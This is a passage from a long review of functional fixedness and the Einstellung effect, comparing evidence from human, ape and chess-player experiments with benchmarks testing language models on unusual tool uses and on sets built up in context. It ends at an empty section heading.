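Young children are not better at inventing tools in general. Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, gave children a narrow tube with a peanut at the bottom, which they could get out by pouring in water until it floated to the top. Only 8% of the four-year-olds managed it, compared with 58% of the eight-year-olds. Younger children are not hindered by functional fixedness, but they lack much of the knowledge and planning that such problems require.

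The same researchers looked for functional fixedness in apes. None of 19 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo solved the peanut problem, though 20% of those at a Ugandan sanctuary did. The Leipzig chimpanzees had long drunk from the water dispenser in their room, so the researchers suspected that they no longer saw it as a source of water for anything else. They installed a new dispenser, tested the animals again, and described the results as suggestive. But five orangutans kept there under the same conditions had all solved the problem on the first trial, so a familiar dispenser can't be enough to cause the failure.

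### A society with few manufactured objects

Functional fixedness might come from industrial life, where people own many objects and each has one narrow purpose. Tim German and Clark Barrett (2005) tested this idea with the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. At the time, the Shuar had a fairly small range of manufactured goods, such as machetes, axes, cooking pots and fishhooks, and used several of them for more than one job.

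German and Barrett used a version of the box task and a second task in which participants had to use a spoon to help a character cross a river. In both tasks, the Shuar participants took longer to pick the crucial object if they had first seen or heard about its usual function. They also took longer to finish the spoon task, but not the box task.

Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary & Learning Outcomes*, which accompanies a psychology textbook, calls functional fixedness universal on the basis of this study. That claim is too strong, because the study covered only one society and two tasks, one of which gave mixed results. The study does show that people can become fixated without growing up among hundreds of single-purpose gadgets.

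### Rewards and rivalry

Sam Glucksberg (1962) offered some people money for solving the candle problem quickly. The fastest quarter would win $5 each, and the fastest person would win $20 (more than $200 today). The others heard only that the experimenter wanted to find out how long such problems usually take.

People competing for money did worse than those who weren't when the tacks were in the box, and slightly but not significantly better when the tacks were outside it. Glucksberg explained that strong motivation makes people slower to give up their dominant habit, which does no harm when that habit is the right one.

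This fits the effect of pressure in the jar experiments. It also suggests that people in the candle experiment aren't ignoring the box out of laziness, because if they were, paying them to try harder would have helped.

Glucksberg's prizes also turned the task into a contest, so his design can't separate the effect of wanting the money from the effect of having rivals. Money may not be the important factor. Öllinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people expected either a competitive or a cooperative negotiation and then worked on the candle problem alone. Those expecting competition were less likely to find the shelf solution.

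### The generic-parts technique

Telling people to be creative gives them nothing specific to do. Tony McCaffrey (2012) designed a procedure for removing the usual function from the way a person describes an object. It works as follows:

1. Break the object into its parts.
2. For each part, ask whether it can be broken down further. If so, do that.
3. Ask whether the description of the part implies a use. If so, describe the part again by its shape and material.
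4. Repeat until no description implies a use.

A candle, for example, consists of wax and a wick. The word "wick" implies burning, so you call it a string, and because "string" implies tying, you then call it interwoven fibrous strands. By then you have noticed that you could tie things with part of the candle, which is easy to miss while you think of that part as a wick.

The technique would also help with the older problems. Someone using it would describe a tack box as flat, stiff pieces of cardboard joined at the edges, and pliers as two heavy pieces of metal joined by a pin.

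In McCaffrey's study, people trained in the technique solved 67% more problems involving functional fixedness than an untrained control group. This is a relative increase, so if the control group had solved three problems out of ten, the trained group would have solved five. The training adds no facts about wicks or boxes, so the people it helped must already have known enough to solve the problems.

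### Unusual tools for language models

In a language model's training text, boxes hold things far more often than they serve as shelves, so the model could acquire something like functional fixedness. The candle problem is a poor test of this because a model could reproduce the published solution. Researchers have therefore had to write new problems.

In an early study, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues asked children, adults and language models to choose an object that could do the job of a missing tool. For holding hot coffee, the models tended to choose a coffee lid, which is associated with coffee, over a plant pot that could hold it. The models of the time did much worse than both children and adults.

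*MacGyver* (2023) is a set of 1,683 everyday problems written to counter functional fixedness. In one, you have to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, long tongs, a broken pool noodle and leaking goggles. Two common errors by the models were proposing physically impossible or irrelevant steps, and using unavailable tools or ignoring the stated limits. These errors don't look much like functional fixedness, because a fixated person sees too few uses for an object, whereas these models proposed uses that the objects didn't have.

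*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) built on Yiu's design with 20 new items, so that models couldn't have seen the answers. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible. Each item named a purpose and asked for a substitute for the usual tool. For example, a table tennis racket could be used to dig a hole.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step, did about as well as the human participants, while the older GPT-3.5 scored far lower. The second experiment added two Claude models and two harder conditions. Offering more objects to choose from lowered the scores of both people and models, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance. Showing the objects as pictures made little difference to people's or GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's considerably.

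Gjerde and colleagues examined the models' written explanations and found that the models could usually identify which properties a task required. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 had more trouble than their successors finding those properties in an unusual object. They also had more trouble disregarding the object's common use, a difficulty close to what Duncker described. The newer models had largely overcome this second difficulty, although Gjerde and colleagues can't rule out that better memorisation explains some of the improvement.

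### A larger test in 2026

In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on about 14,000 problems. They first had GPT-5.2 compile a database of about 3,800 household objects, with their parts, the physical properties of each part, and what each part could be used for. For each problem, they chose an unusual use and then generated a situation that called for it. The tested model receives the situation and a list of objects with their properties, and must name the right object and part.

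On average, the models chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 18% on the stricter measure, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, scored highest, at 26%. All the models did better when the unusual use was a fairly common one.

The low scores are hard to interpret, because each problem has one official answer and many real problems have several. Another language model rated the feasibility of the proposed actions on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.39 when it chose the official object and part, and 4.30 when it chose a different object altogether, so some of those "wrong" answers may well have worked. The ratings of most open models fell much further when they chose the wrong object. When Qian and colleagues had a model compare the official answers with the wrong ones, it chose the official answers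 more than 95% of the time, but they had also given it a written justification of the official answer.

Qian and colleagues also tried something close to McCaffrey's technique. On 100 problems from *MacGyver*, they told GPT-4.1-mini to list the available tools, divide them into parts, work out each part's physical properties and derive possible uses from those. The average feasibility rating rose only from 3.44 to 3.52, and the answers were less creative than those from a plain prompt. On the new benchmark, similar instructions made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's score and raised Llama-3-70B's from about 20% to 23%.

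If fixation on an object's usual function were holding the models back, we would expect this kind of prompt to help more, as the training helped people. But the comparison isn't exact, because McCaffrey's trainees had to replace every word that implied a use, and the prompt doesn't seem to have required that. The problem in *CreativityBench* also lists the parts and their properties, so the model starts with much of the information that people use the technique to work out.

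Results from another version of the test look more like fixedness. Models at first saw only the objects' names and had to ask for each description. GPT-5.2 answered after 2.6 turns on average, and its score fell from 14% to 8% on the same sample of problems. When it chose the wrong object, it had usually not asked for the description of the right one. It may have dismissed the right object because of its name, which would probably mean it was relying on what such objects are normally for. But it could also have stopped too early, which would cause errors even if no object had a usual function.

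### Fixedness or a lack of skill?

These studies mostly measure how good models are at finding substitutes. A model can fail to choose the racket for digging because it treats rackets only as sports equipment, or because it is bad at working out what a flat, rigid blade does to soil. Both failures get the same score. Models also do worse on rare uses, but this doesn't show fixedness, because a model without it would also have learned less about rare uses.

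Duncker could separate the two explanations because one group saw the box in use and the other didn't. Gjerde and colleagues have no such condition, and neither do the main results of *CreativityBench*. The closest is their comparison of different sets of alternatives. Models did better when the other objects on the list had properties similar to those of the right one, perhaps because this drew attention to the property that mattered. If so, the models sometimes know about a use but don't think of it, which is necessary for functional fixedness but doesn't show that the object's usual function stops them from thinking of it.

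The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could write new items like Gjerde's, each in two versions: one in which somebody has just played table tennis with the racket, and one in which the racket is lying in a cupboard. Unlike a person, the same model could take both versions, in separate conversations. Researchers could also ask it separately whether a racket can move loose soil. If the model answers yes, and chooses the racket when it is in the cupboard but overlooks it after the game, it would be showing functional fixedness in Duncker's sense.

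## How a familiar method keeps people from a better one

Several researchers have tracked people's eyes while they worked on a problem to learn how a familiar method gets in their way, which wrong answers and slow times don't show. The best-known explanation from this work is that something familiar in the problem brings a method to mind, and that method then biases the solver's attention. People look mainly at the parts of the problem that the method uses. What they see there fits the method, so they become more confident in it, and they barely examine the parts that a better method would need. Bilalić and colleagues add that people don't notice this and believe they are keeping an open mind.

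Their evidence comes from chess. Serious players have ratings, so researchers can measure how much playing strength a familiar idea costs.

### What a familiar mate costs a chess player

In the position with the smothered mate, both wins start with a queen check that drives the black king into the corner. In the familiar win, White then gives several knight checks and sacrifices the queen next to the king. A black rook has to capture the queen, and the knight mates the king, which is hemmed in by its own pieces. In the shorter win, the queen moves to the edge of the board and threatens a mate that Black can't stop. To remove the familiar win, Bilalić and colleagues moved a black bishop to a square from which it could capture the knight.

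The players had unlimited time and thought aloud. They were rated on an Elo scale with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

| Group | Average rating | Players | Found the short win with the familiar mate available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
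| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. The paired groups are about three standard deviations apart in skill, or 600 rating points, and a player that far behind has almost no chance of winning a game against the stronger one. The groups are small, though, and the equal scores of Candidate Masters and Class C players are weak evidence because both groups scored zero.

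A second experiment, which gives a firmer estimate, used four other positions and allowed different experts five minutes to find the best move. Grandmasters and International Masters together found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. With the familiar move removed, Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%, so the familiar move again lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. In one position, where the familiar move loses the game, only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move.

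Other experts didn't expect these results. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions to the smothered-mate position predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, and one of them told the researchers, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this."

All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who missed the short win searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds before giving up, while the grandmasters found it in a median of 7 seconds, so the players who failed weren't simply less persistent.

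### Why the strongest players did better

In the second experiment, stronger players were more likely to see the best move straight away, before the familiar one. Grandmasters and International Masters did so in half of their attempts, compared with only 9% for Candidate Masters. Stronger players were also better at finding the best move later. In the three positions where anyone saw it straight away, grandmasters and International Masters went on to find it in 11 of their 12 remaining attempts, compared with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

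Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise makes people less rigid. But grandmasters may have seen the rarer winning pattern more often, which would make the better method more familiar to them. To reduce that difference, the researchers tested twelve specialists in one line of play. The players first saw a position in which a well-known plan works, then one in which a bishop on a different square makes it fail. In a third position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan there, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most players thought of the plan and dismissed it, so a familiar objection blocked them rather than a familiar solution.

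This result doesn't fully separate flexibility from knowledge, since the grandmasters also judged the position better. But it counts against the popular idea that deep knowledge makes people rigid within their own field. The evidence for that idea mostly comes from people working outside their field. In a study by Jennifer Wiley, for example, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that suggested misleading baseball answers, but knowing baseball doesn't make someone an expert on word puzzles.

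Whether someone shows an Einstellung effect also depends partly on how hard the better method is for that person to find. Every expert solved a fifth, easier position. All the average players solved it when the familiar move was removed, but fewer than half did when that move was available.

### Where the players looked

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters as they studied one of the two smothered-mate positions. The players who had the familiar mate available all found it. They said they were looking for a shorter win, but they failed to find it. As they searched, their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the short win. Players who saw the other position looked equally at relevant and irrelevant squares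 at first, then began to concentrate on the relevant ones shortly before announcing the short win.

*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, a popular article by Bilalić and McLeod (2014), describes how the players reacted when they learned that the short win had been there all along. One refused to believe it was the same problem and said, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

The effect also persisted after the familiar mate was removed. Players who had failed on the first position then took 78 seconds on average to find the short win, while a comparable group who hadn't seen that position took 37 seconds.

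However, the eye movements don't prove that biased looking caused the failures. A player who is trying to shorten the smothered mate, or rechecking it, will look at the smothered-mate squares because they are thinking about that mate, so looking in the wrong place might be a result of being stuck. It would help to know whether people who eventually find a better method look around more *before* they find it.

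### People who find the shortcut look around earlier

*Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* reports a Nagoya experiment that recorded where students looked while they solved jar problems. The screen showed five jars, A to E, in a row. Students practised the formula C − D − E and then did 50 critical problems, where C − A also worked. For instance, with jars of 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and a target of 14, they could calculate 79 − 24 − 41 or just 79 − 65. Jar A was on the left, and D and E, which only the long formula uses, were on the right, so the direction of a student's gaze gave some idea of which method the student was considering.

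Of the 46 students in the main analysis, 31 found the shortcut at some point. The researchers compared the eye movements of 21 of these finders with those of the 15 students who never found it. In the last two problems they still solved with the long formula, the finders spent 11–12% of their looking time on the left side of the screen, compared with about 3% for the non-finders.

On the first practice problem, the two groups looked at the left side about equally (14% and 16%). In an unplanned follow-up analysis, the non-finders then narrowed their attention as they practised, while the finders hardly did. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* therefore suggests that finders resist the narrowing that comes with repeated success, rather than always looking around more.

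This supports the attention explanation better than the chess study does, because the difference in looking came before the discovery, but it still isn't conclusive. A student who is beginning to suspect a shortcut will glance at jar A before being able to report one, though the researchers excluded four students who admitted holding back. With only 36 students, the test for equal starting points could rule out only large differences. Nobody has shown in this task that making people look left would make them find the shortcut.

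### A familiar word that people hardly look at

An anagram experiment poses a problem for the simplest version of the attention explanation. Ellis and Reingold showed 60 students three letters in the middle of a screen and three single letters around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the outer ones. For example, if the middle letters were CUT and the outer letters included O and H, the answer was TOUCH. The middle letters spelled a word in half of the 72 problems and were scrambled in the other half.

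Students took 15.3 seconds on average to solve the problems with a word in the middle and 13.4 seconds to solve the scrambled ones. They also solved slightly fewer of the problems with a word, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Each look at the middle letters was shorter when they formed a word, and each look at the single letters was longer. If a familiar element works by attracting people's gaze, students should have looked longer at the word.

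Ellis and Reingold think a word is easy to hold in memory, so people can look elsewhere while still thinking about it. The extra time on the single letters may reflect the difficulty of fitting them into something that already seems complete. The same difficulty appears in an older task, where people find it harder to make CRASH by adding a letter to CASH, which is already a word, than by adding one to CRAH.

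The gaze results cover only the anagrams that students solved, which leaves out the times they were most stuck. Even so, a familiar element can slow people down without holding their gaze. The attention explanation can still hold if "attention" includes what people are thinking about as well as where they look, but then eye movements can no longer refute it.

### Choosing what has worked before

Another explanation treats the effect as a choice between methods based on their past success, rather than as a result of attention. Marsha Lovett and John Anderson (1996) developed it in *History of success and current context in problem solving*. They used a task similar to the water-jar problem, in which people add and subtract the lengths of sticks to reach a target length. People's choices depended on which approach had worked before and on which first step seemed to bring them closer to the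 target.

Their account belongs to ACT-R, a computer-based theory of thinking. In ACT-R, each method has an expected gain:

E = P × G − C

P is the estimated chance that the method will work, G is the value of reaching the goal, and C is the method's cost in time or effort. The choice is partly random, so people usually, but not always, pick the method with the higher expected gain.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the goal is worth 20, and the effort is 4 for the long jar formula and 2 for the short method. Each method starts with a record of one success and one failure, so P is 0.5. The expected gain is then 6 for the long formula and 8 for the short method, and with moderate noise, a person picks the long formula about a third of the time. After five practice problems, the long formula has six successes and one failure, so its expected gain rises to 6/7 × 20 − 4 = 13.1. The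 short method is still at 8, and the person now picks the long formula about 85% of the time.

The rule also predicts that people will keep trying the long formula after it fails. One failure lowers the formula's expected gain only to 11, and it takes three failures to lower it to 8. After 40 practice problems, it would take 27 failures to reach 8. That is surely too many for a real person, but the rule correctly predicts that more practice makes people persist longer. Crooks and McNeil's students found the formula much harder to abandon after long practice.

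Another chess experiment fits this explanation well. Pertti Saariluoma (1990) showed 12 players a position with a smothered mate and two shorter wins, and ten of them missed both of these. The players then practised one of the two short wins. When they saw the position again, they found the win they had practised and missed the other.

The explanation accounts less well for grandmasters who see the rarer move first. If the familiar move has succeeded more often, it should come to mind first for them too. Bilalić and colleagues prefer a theory in which experts store very detailed patterns, so that a small difference in the position can bring a rare move to mind. The rule also describes a choice between methods that a person already has available, so it doesn't apply to a solver who hasn't thought of subtracting C from A.

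### Searching among the wrong ideas

Marvin Levine's hypothesis theory deals with that case. In Levine's view, people facing a problem test a set of possible answers of one kind, one after another. If the right answer is of another kind, they won't reach it until they give up on the whole set, which can take a very long time if the set is large.

In experiments published in 1971, Levine gave students several problems in which the correct choice followed a complicated sequence of left and right positions. The next problem had a simple rule, such as always choosing the larger figure. Most of the students hadn't found this rule after about a hundred trials, even though they were told after every choice whether they were right. They were presumably still working through possible sequences.

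John Sweller and William Gee (1978) applied this theory to the Einstellung effect. A series of related problems can help people with a later complex problem but hurt them on a later simple one. Sweller and Gee argued that both happen because the earlier problems teach people what kind of answer to look for, which helps if the next answer is of that kind.

Under the past-success rule, each failure makes the old method a little less attractive, whereas under hypothesis theory, a failure eliminates only one idea and the person moves on to another of the same kind. Hypothesis theory therefore predicts that people will make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, and that a hint about the kind of answer will help far more than being told "wrong" again. The jar solvers who kept starting with the wrong jar even while they looked for an alternative fit this description.

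### Seeing the problem differently

Günther Knoblich and Stellan Ohlsson attribute the difficulty to how people mentally represent the problem. They asked people to correct equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks by moving one stick. In IV = III + III, most people soon move the I to make VI. In III = III + III, the solution is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign to make an equals sign, giving III = III = III. This is harder because people are used to changing the numbers in a sum and leaving the signs alone.

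On this view, people get stuck when they divide up a problem in a way that leaves out the solution. The numeral VI is a loose chunk because its parts, V and I, have meanings of their own, while X is a tight chunk because its two slanted strokes don't, and people rarely think of splitting it. The theory predicts that tighter chunks will be harder to break, and that people will ignore the crucial part until they see the problem differently. Eye movements support the second prediction. People who struggled with problems like the second one looked at the signs no more than expected by chance, according to *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022).

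In *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, Huang, Tang and Hu (2018) tested the effect of practice on problems with Chinese characters. Participants had to remove part of a character to leave another real character. They could break a loose chunk by removing a radical, a component with its own meaning or sound, or a tight chunk by removing a single stroke. After five to eight practice problems with radicals, participants found fewer stroke solutions and took longer to find them than after one.

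In a second experiment, the test character had no removable radical, the feature that had accompanied the practised method. Extra practice still made people slower, though no less accurate. Huang and colleagues conclude that a recently formed set can persist without a similar-looking problem. That would be hard to explain if the effect starts with a familiar cue. But the participants were still taking characters apart on the same screen, which may have been enough of a cue.

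### Saving mental effort

Binz and Schulz, whose reconstruction of Luchins's data treats the long solutions as largely sensible, explain the effect by the cost of changing one's mind. In the standard notation for models of this kind, a solver begins with a probability p(m) of using each method m, based on past problems, and ends with a new probability q(m). The solver picks the q that maximises

Σ q(m) U(m) − (1/β) Σ q(m) log [q(m) / p(m)]

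U(m) is how good method m is for the present problem, so the first sum is the expected quality of the solution. The second sum measures how far the solver has moved from the starting preferences, and 1/β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. When the solver has plenty of time to think, β is high and the penalty is small. The best q(m) is proportional to p(m) × e^(βU(m)).

Suppose practice leaves a solver with a 95% preference for the long formula, and the short method is better by 2 units. If β is 0.5, the solver still uses the long formula 87% of the time. If β is 2, this falls to 26%. Time pressure lowers β, so the model predicts a stronger Einstellung effect under time pressure, which is what the jar experiments found.

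The chess players had as much time as they wanted but stopped looking after about ten seconds. That could be reasonable for someone who believes they would have found any shorter win by then. Strong players seem to believe this, judging by how badly they predicted one another's results. So stopping may have been a sensible decision based on a wrong belief. The model doesn't explain why people who are still searching keep looking at the same squares.

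### People who see the shortcut and don't use it

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn tested whether people miss a better method because they don't see it. They taught 67 American undergraduates to click one square, then a second square, then a triangle. In half of the 48 trials that followed, the triangle appeared only after both squares. In the other half, it was visible from the start, and clicking it immediately counted as correct.

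The students used this shortcut in fewer than 10% of the trials that allowed it, and 60 of the 67 used it half the time or less. Yet before they started the long sequence, they were more likely to look at the triangle's place on the screen when the triangle was there than when it wasn't. In a questionnaire, 29 of the 60 indicated that they had noticed the triangle appearing early.

Half of the students then watched a video of somebody using the shortcut, and the others watched one of the long sequence. Afterwards, those who had seen the shortcut used it in 65% of the trials that allowed it, compared with 9% for the others. But 10 of the 34 students who had seen the shortcut still almost never used it.

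Where people look doesn't easily explain these results. The triangle was the only shape on the screen when the students had to respond, and many looked straight at it. Making the better method more conspicuous has had limited success in other experiments too. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn suggest that the chess and matchstick studies couldn't separate failing to see an alternative from failing to look for one, because the alternative was no more noticeable than the familiar method.

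The ten holdouts are also a problem for the effort explanation. After the video, students no longer had to search for the shortcut, and using it made every trial faster. But nobody had asked them to be quick, and a wrong click caused a three-second delay, so they had a small reason to keep using a sequence that always worked. The past-success rule explains the trials before the video, since most students had never tried the shortcut and it had no record of success. To explain the trials after the video, the rule would have to specify how much a demonstration counts compared with one's own successes.

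Hypothesis theory and the representation account explain this better. A student who thinks the task is to reproduce a sequence will see the triangle as the last step of that sequence, wherever and whenever it appears. When Luchins showed people the short jar method, some answered, "You did not teach us that method." In an earlier experiment with the shapes, telling American participants not to be afraid to try new things made them use the shortcut much more. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn suspect that schooling teaches people to expect one correct procedure per exercise. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the finding that several monkey and ape species get stuck on this task less than people do.

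After the video, only two of the ten holdouts reported noticing that the triangle sometimes appeared early, compared with 14 of the 24 who switched. Some holdouts may have watched the shortcut without recognising it as one, and others may have thought it wasn't allowed. The study can't fully separate these possibilities.

### Why setting a problem aside can help

People who are stuck on a problem sometimes solve it after a break, an effect psychologists call incubation. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies and found a modest benefit on average, which varied with the kind of problem and with what people did during the break.

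Of the explanations for why a break helps, the most relevant to Einstellung effects is that the wrong idea fades. While a method is fresh in someone's mind, they tend to begin each new attempt with it. The chess players who needed 78 seconds instead of 37 were still being slowed by an idea that no longer worked. After a break, the method comes to mind less readily, so the person is more likely to try a different one.

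Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship (1991) gave people puzzles that ask for one word that goes with three others, and showed some of them misleading words next to the puzzle. A break helped mainly the people who had seen the misleading words. If breaks worked only by giving people rest or more time for unconscious thought, they should have helped the others about as much.

The attention and hypothesis explanations can easily explain why the effect fades after a break, since a person who returns to the problem may look at different parts of it or try a different kind of answer. The past-success rule in its simplest form predicts no benefit from a break, because the count of successes and failures stays the same. To predict a benefit, the rule would need to give old successes less weight as time passes.

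A break helps only people who intend to come back to the problem. People know they are stuck on an extinction problem, but on a critical problem they already have an answer that works. The Candidate Masters who said the smothered mate was the shortest win therefore had no reason to return to the position.

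## Sets built up inside a language model's context

Researchers can induce a set in a language model much as Luchins did in people, using a fresh conversation as the control, but few experiments have copied his design exactly. Some repeat an answer instead of a method, and others put something misleading in the prompt without giving the model any practice.

### Misleading words

Alavi Naeini and colleagues were the first to use the term "Einstellung" for language models, in an experiment with puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*. The puzzles themselves contained the misleading words, and there was no practice phase. GPT-4 completely solved at most 7 of 494 puzzles, while the show's contestants solved 285. Showing GPT-4 up to ten solved puzzles first made little difference.

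The researchers swapped groups between puzzles at random to measure how much the misleading words hurt performance. Each group kept its four words but no longer appeared with the words that the puzzle-setters had chosen to suggest false groups. Given no examples, GPT-4 got 595 of 1,976 groups right, up from 239 in the original puzzles. The groups required the same knowledge in both versions, so the misleading words probably caused most of the difference. But GPT-4 still missed 70% of the groups, so it must have had other difficulties.

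### Repeating the same answer

A baby who has found a toy under box A several times will often reach for box A again after watching someone hide the toy under box B. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and most babies outgrow it around twelve months. Han, Song and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024), using multiple-choice questions cut to two options. They showed each model solved examples in which the answer was always A, then asked a question whose answer was B. For comparison, they also tested each model after ordinary examples.

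The table gives the scores after 25 examples, first with ordinary examples and then with examples whose answer was always A.

| Model | MathQA (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA | Winogrande (causal reasoning) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% → 6% | 92% → 62% | 50% → 28% | 96% → 90% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% → 24% | 92% → 90% | 86% → 78% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% → 92% | 98% → 96% | 98% → 96% | 96% → 94% |
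| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% → 28% | 94% → 92% | 82% → 82% | 92% → 94% |

The fall from 36% to 6% is hard to interpret because, even after ordinary examples, Llama3-8b scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A solver who doesn't know the answer and has just seen 25 As in a row might sensibly guess A.

Guessing could also explain the result with only three examples, where Llama3-8b fell from 62% to 22% on MathQA. A model that knew 24% of the answers would score 62% if it guessed evenly on the rest, but 24% if it guessed A on all of them.

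The CommonsenseQA result is better evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that normally scores 92% answers about 84% of the questions correctly without guessing, so it should still score about 84% if it answers A on the rest. Llama3-8b scored 62%, so the run of As probably made it miss some questions it would otherwise have got right. The other three models' scores hardly changed on those questions.

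Qwen1.5-7b even improved on MathQA. The ordinary prompts don't seem to have always listed the correct answer second, so a model that favours option B would score higher after the change.

In the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) attribute the result to a weak ability to suppress habitual responses, known as inhibitory control. Song and Han also ran this experiment. The survey attributes this weakness partly to training on next-word prediction, which favours completing a pattern over deliberate reasoning. But people usually put examples in a prompt so that the model will continue the pattern. A run of identical answers is therefore a somewhat ambiguous instruction, and it gives the model an answer to repeat rather than a method.

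### Long equations and shortcuts

An experiment from January 2025 was closer to the jar problems, because its equations could be solved by a long method or a shortcut. To solve 5 + 2 + 3 = ? + 3, for instance, one can add up the left side and subtract 3, or notice that the 3s cancel and add 5 and 2. The researchers gave three models problems of both kinds and varied the order.

The results are weak evidence of an Einstellung effect. Each condition had only six problems, so one answer could change a score by 17 percentage points. Earlier examples mostly raised accuracy. Most importantly, the order of the problems did not change the number of steps in the models' solutions. If practice with the long method had created a harmful set, the models should have taken more steps on the shortcut problems that followed it.

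### Unrelated examples before altered riddles

Gomez Wannaz (2025), in *ICL Optimized Fragility*, tested whether in-context learning (ICL), or learning from examples in the prompt, makes a model more likely to fall back on a famous answer. GPT-OSS:20b, a small open model from OpenAI, attempted three of Williams and Huckle's altered puzzles ten times each. The puzzles included the farmer with three secure compartments and the game show where the host opens no door.

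The model got 43% right without examples, 16% with simple questions and answers in the prompt, and 10% with either incoherent examples or examples in a symbolic language. With examples that included the reasoning steps, it still got 43%. On ordinary general-knowledge questions, all five kinds of prompt raised accuracy from 88% to between 91% and 99%.

None of the examples had anything to do with the riddles, so the model must have learned to ferry the goat first during training. The examples may have made it answer more hastily. It averaged 66 seconds on the riddles without examples and 15 seconds with the simple ones. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the model took 46 seconds with the incoherent examples and still scored only 10%.

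The figures should be read with some caution. Thirty attempts at three riddles are much weaker evidence than attempts at thirty different riddles would be. The reported counts also don't add up. The answers listed for the model without examples total 20, not 30. For another prompt, the counts total 24, and its 3 correct answers don't match the stated accuracy of 30%. Gomez Wannaz tested the differences in response time for statistical significance, but not the differences in accuracy.

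### Thirty turns of a complicated method

*MemTrapBench* includes a much larger test based on Luchins's idea. Of its 1,050 conversations, 350 test whether a model gets stuck on a method that has worked before. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations from the researchers' outlines, and human reviewers checked them.

The problems gradually get harder over the 30 to 40 turns of practice with one complicated strategy. Each of the assistant's replies is correct and includes a section of laborious technical checks, which makes tedious work look normal. The final question has the same tone and format but a very short solution. The old strategy would still work, though extremely slowly, so the question is a critical problem in the same sense as in the water-jar experiments.

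Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 out of 100 on the final questions when given them alone and 44 when also given the whole conversation. Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, fell from 63 to 51. The researchers also tried four memory systems, which store past conversations and retrieve the parts that seem relevant. The best of these, LightMem, raised Gemini's score to 65 and Qwen's to 57, but with the other three, Qwen scored slightly lower than it had with the full conversation.

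Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses for correctness and for qualities such as format, relevance and efficiency, so these average scores don't measure how often the models were wrong.

Some of the test problems are also ambiguous. In one conversation, the user asks twenty times for a way to make 24 from four numbers. The assistant uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and eight times it says it can't find a solution. The user then gives it 0, 2, 2 and 8. The official solution uses a power and a factorial: 2² is 4, 8 − 4 + 0 is 4, and 4! (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is 24. The expected wrong answer is that it can't be done.

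But the user has never said that factorials are allowed, and the conversation suggests that they aren't. One of the sets the assistant had just given up on was 2, 1, 2 and 2, which a factorial solves easily: (2 + 2)! × (2 − 1) = 24. The user accepted the assistant's reply and moved on. A model could reasonably infer from this that only basic arithmetic is allowed.

*MemTrapBench* counters that the models use factorials when they see the question alone, so they can't be assuming that the game excludes factorials. This doesn't answer the objection, because the conversation gives them a reason to assume it. Another recorded response is harder to excuse, because a solver who thought factorials were against the rules should have said that there was no solution. After seeing an earlier game solved with basic arithmetic, a model instead answered that 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, when the result is 32.

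A long conversation might also lower scores just by being long. The researchers checked this in two other parts of the benchmark by replacing the misleading history with a similar but harmless one. In one of those parts, a user first insists that all output from a drone-maintenance project follow a strict template, and much later asks for a battery voltage "as a simple number". On a subset of such cases, Gemini scored 92 with no history, 94 with a harmless history and 31 with the strict rules, so length did not cause the drop there. The part about familiar methods lacks this check, which would require an equally long conversation whose problems call for different methods.

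The researchers also tried warning the model that earlier turns can lock it into one way of solving a problem, and that it should use them only where they fit the current question. On a sample from the whole benchmark, this raised the score with full history by 11.8 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Qwen. Luchins's far less specific warning, "Don't be blind," also had uneven effects, helping some people and not others.

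### Copying earlier replies

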